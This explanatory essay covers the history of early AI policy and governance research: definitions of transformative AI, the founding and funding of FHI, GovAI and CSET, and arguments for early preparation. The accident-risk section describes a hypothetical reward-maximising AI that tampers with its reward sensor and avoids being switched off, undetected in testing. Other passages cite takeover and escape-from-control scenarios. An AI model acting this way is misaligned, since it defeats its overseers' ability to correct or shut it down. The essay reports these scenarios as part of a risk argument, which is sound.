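# Early AI policy research from 2016 and the effort to prepare society for transformative AI

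## What did "AI policy" and "transformative AI" mean in 2016?

AI policy is the analysis and practice of a society's decisions about artificial intelligence. Governments make some of these decisions, and companies, universities and international bodies make many of the others. Around 2016, a handful of people began to work full time on how institutions should handle AI far more capable than any that then existed. Much of their work relied on the term "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) had defined it in May of that year as, roughly, AI that would change the world as much as farming or industry did. No such AI existed at the time, and most experts thought none was close.

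### AI in 2016

The most famous AI system of 2016 was AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. The year before, another system had learned to play many Atari video games about as well as a person, without special tuning for each game. Software was also getting much better at recognizing images and speech. In ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, the best entry's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On a standard set of recorded speech, transcription errors fell from about 24% with the older methods of 2011 to about 8% in 2015. Most of these gains came from deep learning, a technique in which a program adjusts the connections in a large network of simple units until its outputs fit the examples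 it has seen.

Each AI system in 2016 did one thing. The technical publisher O'Reilly pointed out that AlphaGo could not play chess or the quiz game Jeopardy even at a basic level. That September, a panel of seventeen experts reported in the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) that they had found no "general purpose" AI anywhere, and that each application took years of specialised research. They expected self-driving cars, delivery drones and better medical diagnosis by 2030, but thought a race of superhuman robots was nowhere on the horizon and probably not possible.

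The White House agreed a month later. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), officials credited "narrow AI" with useful commercial work, such as planning trips, recommending products and targeting advertisements. They saw a "broad chasm" between this and general AI, which they put at least decades away, so they thought worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. They also argued that the right policies for the next few years were almost exactly the same whether or not the worries were justified, because the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already at hand.

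GovAI is a research institute founded in those years to study the long-term questions. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the most impressive systems of that period were "more or less toys", scientific marvels with little practical significance. He also called the institute's founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, speculative.

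There was still reason to take the premise seriously, because the same broad method had produced the advances in vision, speech and games. Karnofsky set out two views of what this meant. On one, every kind of intellectual work needs its own algorithms, so progress must come through a very large number of specialised insights. On the other, a few general methods might enable AI to do most kinds of intellectual work in quick succession. He thought the evidence fitted both views, though deep learning had made the second more credible. The Stanford panel expected each application to take years of custom construction, which fits the first view much better. Whether planning for world-changing AI looked prudent or silly to someone depended more on which view they held than on any single result, including AlphaGo's.

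### What Bostrom had put on the table

The idea of machines far more intelligent than people was decades old by 2016. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a book about it, *Superintelligence* (2014), and Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, credited Bostrom, Bill Gates and Elon Musk with bringing the issue to public attention. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. He argued that an AI able to improve AI might set off an "intelligence explosion", a very fast rise in capability, and that whoever led at that moment might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He also argued that such a powerful system could cause human extinction if its goals did not match human ones.

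Most of the attention went to the last claim, which is largely a problem for engineers. The other two raise political questions about how much warning there would be and whether one project or many would hold the power. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Allan Dafoe (2018) referred newcomers to the book's chapters on the speed of an intelligence explosion, decisive advantage, and worlds with several competing powers.

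Critics often replied that experts did not expect such machines soon. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had sat on the Stanford panel, made this case with survey data. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom had never assumed superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) recount the exchange in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* and think the two sides really differed over how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now. That seems right, because a danger fifty years away can still merit work today if the danger is large enough and the work is slow, and a survey about dates cannot settle whether it does.

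### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky came to AI as a grant-maker. He led the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and judged a cause first by how many people it affected and how deeply. This approach is typical of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Karnofsky had met his main technical advisers on AI (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) partly through the movement, which also supplied much of the early funding and staff for this kind of AI policy research.

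He began by asking what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether AI could compare. His answer to the first part was the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hence the first, rough definition: transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, either of them. Because this left so much to judgement, he added a second definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

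- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, and that technology later wins wide recognition as the main driver of a change on this scale.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a change itself.

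In the first case, AI does the research, and something else, perhaps a new source of energy, causes the transformation. In the third, the AI technology causes it directly. Karnofsky used the word "unaided" to distinguish such AI clearly from the tools of 2016, not to predict that human scientists would stop working. He expected that people and machines might well work faster together. Because the second case specifies a date, its test would stay the same even if people moved into new kinds of work as machines took over the old.

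Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything that met the second would quite likely meet the first. He also hoped the second would help people judge whether transformative AI had arrived. Of its cases, an observer could check only the one about jobs as events unfold. The cases of the scientist and of the AI-centred technology depend on which technology was the main driver of a historic transition, and nobody can say that until the transition is well under way.

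### Why define AI by its effects?

Three rival terms were in use, all defined by comparing machines with people. A superintelligence would surpass people in virtually everything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform any intellectual task that a human can. High-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys, could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky expected that a system of any of these kinds would probably count as transformative under the case about jobs. But a system could be transformative without being any of the three. It might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, yet be useless at most other work.

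Daniel Dewey, in *Potential risks from advanced AI*, explained transformative AI with a chart of energy use. Before industrialisation, people relied on traditional biofuels. Over the Industrial Revolution, these shrank to a very small share of the total, and most human activity came to depend on new energy sources. By analogy, AI would be transformative if most human influence on the world came to run through AI systems, whether or not those systems think as people do.

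Defining transformative AI by its effects had clear advantages for policy work. A minister or regulator has to deal with what a technology does to jobs, armies and elections, and can leave the question of machine consciousness to others. The definition also covers the dangers of AI with only partial abilities. AI could greatly increase a state's power to watch its citizens without being superintelligent, and the remedies for that would have little in common with the remedies for a machine that escapes control. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) added that the definition is diplomatically useful, because scholars who think human-level AI is centuries away, or impossible, can still discuss the very large effects of less capable AI.

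Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI was vague. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it unless they already knew the funder's work. He found this understandable, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was common and sounded similar but usually referred to something much smaller. Consultants and officials were using the same vocabulary, and by 2018 the White House was saying that AI was "quickly transforming American life". To show the scale he had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death, the two world wars, and the later waves of industrial technology known as the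 second and third industrial revolutions.

Specialists also defined "transformative AI" in different ways. Dafoe deliberately used a broader concept, AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He conceded that this breadth might draw attention away from the most important effects. But he noted that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people, so a researcher who waits for something that does may miss the start. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, counted AI as transformative if it replaced humans in at least half of economically useful work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels, modeled on nuclear weapons, electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and reserved Karnofsky's sense for the highest, "radically transformative AI". Open Philanthropy (2024), the funder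 that coined the term, described it partly by comparison with human intelligence, a measure Karnofsky had set aside.

### Policy, strategy, governance and safety

The field went by several names. The broad definition of AI policy at the head of this section follows Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written in 2017 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, deliberately chose the word "societal" over "governmental" because many of the people who make decisions about AI work outside government. "AI strategy" meant the study of the largest questions within AI policy, such as whether control of advanced AI should be spread widely or kept in few hands, and which research problems should come first. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe called for research on "AI grand strategy", a phrase that draws more on the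 study of great powers than on public administration.

"AI governance" largely replaced these names from 2018. In his agenda of that year, Dafoe described the governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI for the good. He set it beside AI safety, which deals with the technical side of building AI. Safety covers how to make a system reliably follow its designers' intentions, while governance covers whether a company with a close rival will take the time to check that it does. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, pointed out that "governance" is also ambiguous in another way. It can mean the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, good or bad, or it can mean a good set of such processes, one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and able to adapt.

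### Near-term and long-term issues

All of this work also distinguished short-term from long-term issues, and researchers argued over which deserved priority. Brundage defined short-term issues as those society was already dealing with, such as liability for driverless cars, fairly small-scale job losses, biased algorithms and automated surveillance. Long-term issues were those that would arise, or become much more serious, only once AI was much more advanced, such as accidents with systems beyond human control or instability between states.

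The line between short-term and long-term problems was never firm. Brundage himself warned that "long-term" problems might arrive sooner than many people expected, and that the worst economic effects might come after the safety problems. He listed surveillance as a short-term issue, but Karnofsky used it as an example of a technology that could transform the world. Prunkl and Whittlestone attributed the confusion to the way the two labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Brundage, for example, defined "short-term" by the date of a problem and "long-term" by the capability of the machine. Some subjects fit neither category well. If the data-hungry systems of 2016 eroded people's expectations of privacy over several decades, that would be a long-term effect of near-term AI, and neither camp would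 have had an obvious reason to study it.

The labels are still used despite the criticism. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sorts risks into short-term, mid-term and long-term. In 2017 the labels were at least useful for describing how unevenly work in the field was divided. Brundage estimated that less than a tenth of all work on AI policy dealt specifically with the highly capable systems that might come later.

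## Who first worked on AI policy full time, and who paid for it?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, recommended a $1.5 million grant for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre on AI policy, with Nick Bostrom as director. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) describes the applicants' plan to design policies that governments and companies could adopt, and to test them "for a transformative technology in advance of its creation". The policy grant was large compared with the $88,050 FLI recommended from the same programme for a summer course led by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's advisers. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded FLI's grants.

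In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), Brundage recalled that a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had led to an open letter on AI. Thousands of people signed it, many of them AI scientists, and Musk then gave FLI money for research.

The new body was called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. It seems to have mainly funded research at existing institutes. The three publications in Kumar's profile all had authors at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford.

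Several organisations can claim an earlier start. Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005, and its researchers had built a mathematical model of an AI arms race before the grant arrived. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, in 2011, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Campaigners against autonomous weapons launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. If the test is steady attention to how society should handle catastrophic risks, including AI, GCRI probably has the best claim among the research groups, but it also studied nuclear war and other dangers. Paid posts devoted solely to policy on advanced AI were rarer, and the one FHI filled in 2016 is among the first clear examples.

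### Oxford, Yale and the start of GovAI

The Future of Humanity Institute grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people, including research associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Most of the researchers worked on technical safety with DeepMind, biological risks, or the philosophy of the long-term future rather than AI policy. The institute raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year for all of its work.

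The new recruits who mattered most for AI policy were Miles Brundage, who became policy research fellow for the joint centre, and Carrick Flynn, who became research project manager. Even Brundage was not quite full time, since he was also finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University. Colleagues with other main interests also talked to governments. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee, and Niel Bowerman to a European Parliament committee.

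Flynn also helped Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group. By the end of 2016 it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford listed the group among its own achievements, while GovAI now describes it as based at Yale. Both descriptions are fair, because Oxford employed Flynn and Yale employed Dafoe.

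FHI planned to hire a leading specialist in international relations from a top American university in 2017. Dafoe fitted the description, and that year he and Bostrom became co-directors of a new Governance of AI Program in Oxford. In 2018 the program was renamed the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, partly to signal planned growth, but it remained within FHI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* lists five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates, and one and a half project-manager posts shared by Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung.

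These name changes explain why accounts of GovAI's age differ. Its website gives 2018 as the founding year. Ben Garfinkel, the current director, counted back ten years from the start of 2026, which leads to the Yale group. Kumar traces the programme to the joint centre of 2015. Mostly the same small group did the work throughout.

### Cambridge and the companies

The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, paid for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in Cambridge in 2016. FHI won a share of the grant. The planners hoped the centre would extend the joint Oxford-Cambridge work over the following decade by bringing in specialists in governance, policy and machine learning. In February 2017 the two universities held a workshop on the malicious use of AI, with confirmed participants from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The centre is still running. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh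 directs its programme on AI futures and responsibility and also sits on GovAI's board.

Companies were hiring too. OpenAI had started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with more than $1 billion in funding commitments. Jack Clark began its policy work in 2016. He had been a journalist at Bloomberg, where by his own account he was the world's only neural-network reporter. He rose to policy director and wrote a weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, which Brundage recommended to anyone who wanted to keep up with the technology.

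DeepMind was looking for a policy researcher in the middle of 2017. When Wiblin asked Brundage which vacancy he most wanted someone to fill, he named that one. He thought policy staff inside a laboratory would see problems as they arose from real systems, while academics had to imagine them. But in his careers guide he was confident about recommending only certain kinds of job at DeepMind and OpenAI, mainly in safety, policy and security.

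### How short was the list in 2017?

Brundage published the guide on 7 June 2017. It includes a list of places for long-term policy research, which he called nearly comprehensive. The list now has eight entries: the two Cambridge centres (which share an entry), GovAI, DeepMind, Google Brain (then Google's other large AI laboratory), OpenAI, GCRI, the Center for a New American Security in Washington, and Harvard's Belfer Center.

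The guide's publisher, 80,000 Hours, has since revised the list. GovAI did not exist under that name in 2017, so its entry must have been added later, presumably to replace one for FHI. The Belfer entry refers to a report on AI and national security that came out in July 2017, a month after the guide. In his interview with Wiblin, published the day before the guide, Brundage named FHI, the two Cambridge centres, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, and Wiblin added FLI. The entries for the Cambridge centres, DeepMind and OpenAI are therefore probably original. GCRI's may well be too, given its age, but the interview does not confirm this.

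Even this short list of eight, or perhaps six, organisations exaggerates the number of jobs, because several of them employed hundreds of engineers and very few people on policy. The guide also includes advice from Nick Beckstead, who was making grants at Open Philanthropy. When Brundage and his editors asked him for three people who could supervise a doctorate in AI policy, he could confidently name only Dafoe. Dafoe, Flynn, Clark and Helen Toner, who made up a good part of the field, had all commented on drafts of the guide.

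Brundage estimated that long-term work made up less than a tenth of AI policy work. He contrasted it with a larger and faster-growing body of work on subjects such as driverless cars and drones. New groups such as AI Now were also studying the harms of existing algorithms. Brundage gave no count to support his estimate, but it is believable as a rough proportion, since the people doing long-term work would have fitted into a small lecture room.

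### Open Philanthropy and the Washington think tank

In 2018 Dafoe predicted that the research community would probably be much more substantial within two years. He was right, and most of the growth came from one decision by Open Philanthropy. Little of it happened at GovAI, which added two researchers in the following year.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). This was more than 36 times what FLI had recommended for the joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* attributes the grant's size partly to the long commitment a new centre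 needs, and argues that officials would handle AI better if they were well advised.

CSET's founders had worked in intelligence, defence and military law, while FHI in Oxford had mostly philosophers and political scientists. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. William Hannas had been an analyst of Chinese science at the Central Intelligence Agency, Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of a military appeals court. CSET meant to brief American officials, so it needed people those officials already trusted. Open Philanthropy had asked leaders in defence and intelligence about Matheny before it committed the money.

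Open Philanthropy considered Matheny so important that it expected to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021, and Dewey Murdick had succeeded him by the time CSET announced a large increase in its funding. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The three grants in Open Philanthropy's records add up to $101.9 million. By contrast, the Hewlett Foundation's grant to Georgetown University for work on AI and cybersecurity was $2 million.

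| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | Joint Oxford-Cambridge centre | $1.5 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3 million |
| 2018 | FLI | GovAI | $276,000 |
| 2018 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | GovAI, jointly with the political scientist Baobao Zhang | $250,000 |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million over five years |
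| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | CSET | $2 million over two years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $38.9 million over three years |

The £13.3 million went to FHI as a whole, and GovAI was only one part of it. Even allowing for that, Open Philanthropy supplied well over 90% of the money in the table. But at the time of the CSET grant, it was still giving less each year to reduce risks from AI than to either global health or scientific research.

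Several organisations relied on one funder and could have closed at once if it had changed its mind. This reliance also gave a few grant-makers a large say in which questions researchers could afford to study. But Murdick, CSET's director, said that the grants let researchers pursue the most important topics without committing to short-term deliverables, which he thought was unusual among think tanks. A university group that lived on a series of small grants would have had less of this freedom.

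### How people moved between the organisations

Helen Toner has held roles at most of these organisations. She trained as a chemical engineer and worked in consulting before joining the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI. She next lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of GovAI. In 2019 she joined CSET's founding team as director of strategy. She also sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the directors dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. She became CSET's interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to its *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but CSET's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director. She also sits on GovAI's board.

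The funder and the people it funded were closely connected. Open Philanthropy, for example, had employed Toner, then supported the institute she was affiliated with in Beijing, then launched the think tank that hired her. This was hard to avoid because few people knew both AI and the policy world. People who judged each other's work had often been colleagues, or expected to become colleagues.

Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington before he turned to AI, which he thought was more neglected. He went from FHI to OpenAI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2019* lists him under both affiliations as an author of OpenAI publications, so for a time he was attached to both a university institute and a company it studied. He stayed at OpenAI until 2024. By then Clark had left to co-found Anthropic, and Dafoe had moved from Oxford to DeepMind. Within a few years, three of the people who had done most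 to start the field had worked for the leading AI developers.

Jade Leung went furthest into government. While managing projects at GovAI, she wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured. She finished it in 2019, and it was the first doctoral thesis to come out of the centre. After a period at OpenAI, she joined what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. By November 2025 she was its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Most recently, on 23 September 2026, she was promoted to vice-chair of the institute and also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

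Anderljung, who shared the project-manager work with her in 2018, stayed at GovAI and now directs its policy and research. He too has worked in government, on secondment to the Cabinet Office, and he was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither of them started in a senior research post, but in a group of five researchers, the people who organised the work evidently learned the subject too.

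### FHI's closure and the field in 2025 and 2026

GovAI left Oxford University in 2021. Around the end of that year, the 80,000 Hours career review *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* described GovAI, with Garfinkel as acting director, as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to the movement. GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation.

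Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024. FHI had given the field its first policy fellow and its first research programme, but much of the policy work had moved elsewhere by the time it closed. GovAI survived the closure because it had already left.

GovAI has since grown quickly, ending 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, up from about 30 a year earlier. Its research team grew from 11 people to 17. Its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million, about eight times the whole grant for the joint centre of 2015. Open Philanthropy is still a funder, alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. The British office moved from Oxford to London in April 2025.

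The number of people trying to enter the field has risen faster than the number of places. GovAI's first fellowship, in the summer of 2019, drew over 250 applications for five places, or about one place for every fifty applications. In 2025, its three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications. GovAI's annual report gives the number of fellows as 81 in one passage and 74 in another, but either way fewer than one applicant in 200 got in. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

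CSET reached about 50 staff within its first few years and was still that size in autumn 2025, when Toner described her new job in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People’s Voice*. Together the two organisations therefore employ around 90 people. This is a low minimum for the field, because a worldwide total would also have to include the policy teams of AI companies, the staff of government bodies such as the AI Security Institute, and university researchers who work on the subject part time. There is no agreed definition of which of them count.

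The same difficulty affects earlier figures. The 80,000 Hours review counted "only a handful" of researchers on strategy or long-term policy, yet it also said that, until recently, newcomers had needed to become one of the top 30 or so people in the field. Neither number can have included everyone at CSET, which had passed 50 staff at about the same time. Many of those staff studied semiconductors, the technical workforce or Chinese military purchasing. In 2017 Brundage would probably have classed much of that as short-term work, but by 2025 GovAI's own researchers were doing similar work, such as comparing the cost of data centres in America and the Gulf.

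## Why prepare institutions before the technology exists?

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would spend more senior staff time on AI that year than on any other cause. He called this a bet and did not think AI systems at the time posed the dangers that worried him. He based his case on the three criteria his organisation applied to every cause: how important the problem is, how neglected it is, and whether more work on it would help.

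### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The argument that this work was important was based on how much AI might change society. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was much more confident that it was at least 1%. He expected AI to do good on balance, through better medical diagnosis, safer roads and faster science. But he also saw risks, which he grouped by how the harm would occur.

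One reason to prepare early was the risk of misuse. AI might speed up the invention of another very powerful technology, which a dictator or terrorist group might get hold of. Karnofsky thought the possible damage was nearly limitless and might be permanent.

AI can cause accidents without anyone intending harm, because as a system becomes more capable, it finds ways of reaching its goal that its engineers did not expect. Karnofsky's example was a program that learns by maximising a reward signal. A program that plays Atari games can raise its reward only by playing well. A far more capable program acting in the real world might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then avoid being switched off so that the reward continues. Tests in a restricted setting might never reveal the problem, because the program could not tamper with the sensor there. Karnofsky thought a global catastrophe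 of this kind was fairly unlikely, since he expected people to take precautions. But he found that researchers disagreed widely about it, and he could imagine changing his own mind within a year or so.

Karnofsky treated harm from the ordinary, widespread use of AI as a separate category, by which he mainly meant lost jobs and greater inequality. Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on these problems because he expected them to develop gradually, which would leave time to respond. He also thought they were less extreme than misuse or accidents, and that more people were already studying them. This ranking was tentative and depended a good deal on the harms developing gradually. In the same essay, Karnofsky noted that a few breakthroughs with very general uses could make AI improve quickly, which would give society less time to adapt to any of its effects, including those on jobs.

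Few organisations worked on these risks, and their staff overlapped little with mainstream AI research, which Karnofsky could cite as evidence of neglect. Open Philanthropy had also requested 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle, especially sceptics, and had held 25. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. This is weak evidence that the field agreed with him, because a few prominent researchers he suspected were sceptics declined to talk. The conversations are better evidence of neglect, because most of the researchers who did talk had spent little time on the question.

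Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. Transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, but he thought it could quite plausibly be more than a century away, and work on something so distant and poorly understood "could easily be futile".

### An illustration of the expected-value argument

Karnofsky held that the stakes more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a familiar problem is certain to do 1,000 units of harm, and that transformative AI would do 100,000 if it arrived and went badly. The harm that a grant can be expected to prevent is the chance that the problem arises, times the chance that it goes badly, times the harm it would then do, times the share of that harm that the grant removes.

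| Case | Chance it arises | Chance it goes badly | Harm | Share prevented | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| AI, starting assumptions | 10% | 100% | 100,000 | 1% | 100 |
| AI less likely to arrive | 1% | 100% | 100,000 | 1% | 10 |
| AI usually goes well | 10% | 10% | 100,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Early work less effective | 10% | 100% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
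| AI usually goes well and early work is less effective | 10% | 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Under the starting assumptions, the AI grant does ten times as much good as the grant for the familiar problem. But this treats disaster as certain if transformative AI arrives, which is much more pessimistic than Karnofsky was. If the chance of disaster is only one in ten, the two grants do equal good. If early work is also a tenth as effective, the grant for the familiar problem does far more good.

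The result therefore depends less on the 10% than on the assumption that the harm would be a hundred times as large, which nobody had measured. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction can raise that figure until the other columns hardly matter, while someone who thinks the worst case is a severe recession can lower it until AI loses in every row. Very large stakes can also make almost any far-fetched project look worthwhile, so Karnofsky needed the tractability test, which gives a grant that prevents nothing a score of zero however high the stakes are.

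### Why not wait?

Acting now needs a justification beyond the size of the expected harm, and Brundage gave three reasons for urgency in his 2017 careers guide. Solutions could take a long time to implement. Some questions were easier to deal with while AI was less advanced and fewer people had fixed views or interests to defend. Nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so sudden advances were possible.

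Brundage's point about delay depends on his point about sudden advances, because slow institutions would matter little if everyone could count on decades of warning. His point about interests holds even with that much warning. If people knew that advanced AI was forty years away, they would still find it easier to agree on how to share the profits before any existed and before the companies earning them had hired lobbyists.

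Dafoe turned the worry about time into a planning scenario. In it, a leading AI laboratory concludes a year from now that, with a big push, it could probably reach superhuman ability in strategically important fields within 6 to 24 months. These might include hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis, lie detection, engineering and perhaps AI research itself. The laboratory would not know which ability would come first, how several modest abilities might combine, or how hard it would be to make the systems safe. Dafoe described the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario and the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. That preparation would include working out what the laboratory should do, whom it should tell, and what agreement would keep its rivals from racing.

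Dafoe called the scenario urgent "though not implausible", and offered it as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Its 6 to 24 months is short compared with the time other things take. A student who began a doctorate on the subject on the day of the laboratory's discovery would probably still be writing it when the systems arrived. Dafoe allowed that the changes might instead come gradually over decades, which would make them easier to anticipate, but he also listed ways they could come quickly. For example, somebody might find a better algorithm when a large stock of computing hardware that can run it is already in place.

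Dafoe's view had some historical support. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they built an aeroplane two years later. Dafoe also mentioned penicillin, which took about ten years after Alexander Fleming discovered it to be convincingly demonstrated and attract a major funder. Inventors can misjudge how close a technology is, and other people can be slow to recognize its uses.

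Dafoe also argued that so few people were preparing because the main dangers of advanced AI are negative externalities, or harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that cuts corners to release a system first keeps the profit but shares the risk with its competitors' customers, people in other countries and future generations, most of whom have no say in its decision. A national government has a similar reason to do too little, because foreigners and future people do not vote in its elections.

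This is a good argument for institutions that can represent the people who bear the risk. It is a weaker argument for building them early, since governments have dealt with many externalities, such as factory smoke, long after the harm began. Dafoe went further and thought that the right institutions were plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for handling the risks. "Sufficient" seems too strong, unless the institutions could also hold developers back until engineers solved the technical problems.

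### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem facing anyone who wants to steer a new technology. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known sentence, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

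The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Later, everyone could see the harm, but so much depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too.

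The dilemma supports early action on AI, because rules and habits are easiest to change before an industry depends on them. It also supports waiting, because the harms that will matter most are hard to predict early on. For example, an official trying to prevent the harms of motoring in 1908 might well have passed a law about frightened horses.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Croy objected that this advice still depends on forecasts, because keeping a technology correctable costs money and nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of what may go wrong. In 1908, for example, nobody would have known to monitor the air. Croy thought that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.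 When people know very little, he thought, they should pursue several different approaches, including some that are easy to correct.

AI policy in 2016 was in this middle position. Researchers could not say what transformative AI would look like, but they could already name surveillance, autonomous weapons and badly specified goals as likely sources of trouble. Collingridge's remedy also works only if people can still make the correction, a limit that matters more for AI than for cars. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, made the related point in 2017 that someone who wants to influence the long-run course of civilisation cannot run several experiments and keep the best one.

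### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, became the best-known critic of early preparation. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he likened efforts to stop AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, but working on that now was not productive. He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

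The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that the right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies were spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He thought it was fairer to compare AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars that didn't consider what people would breathe there.

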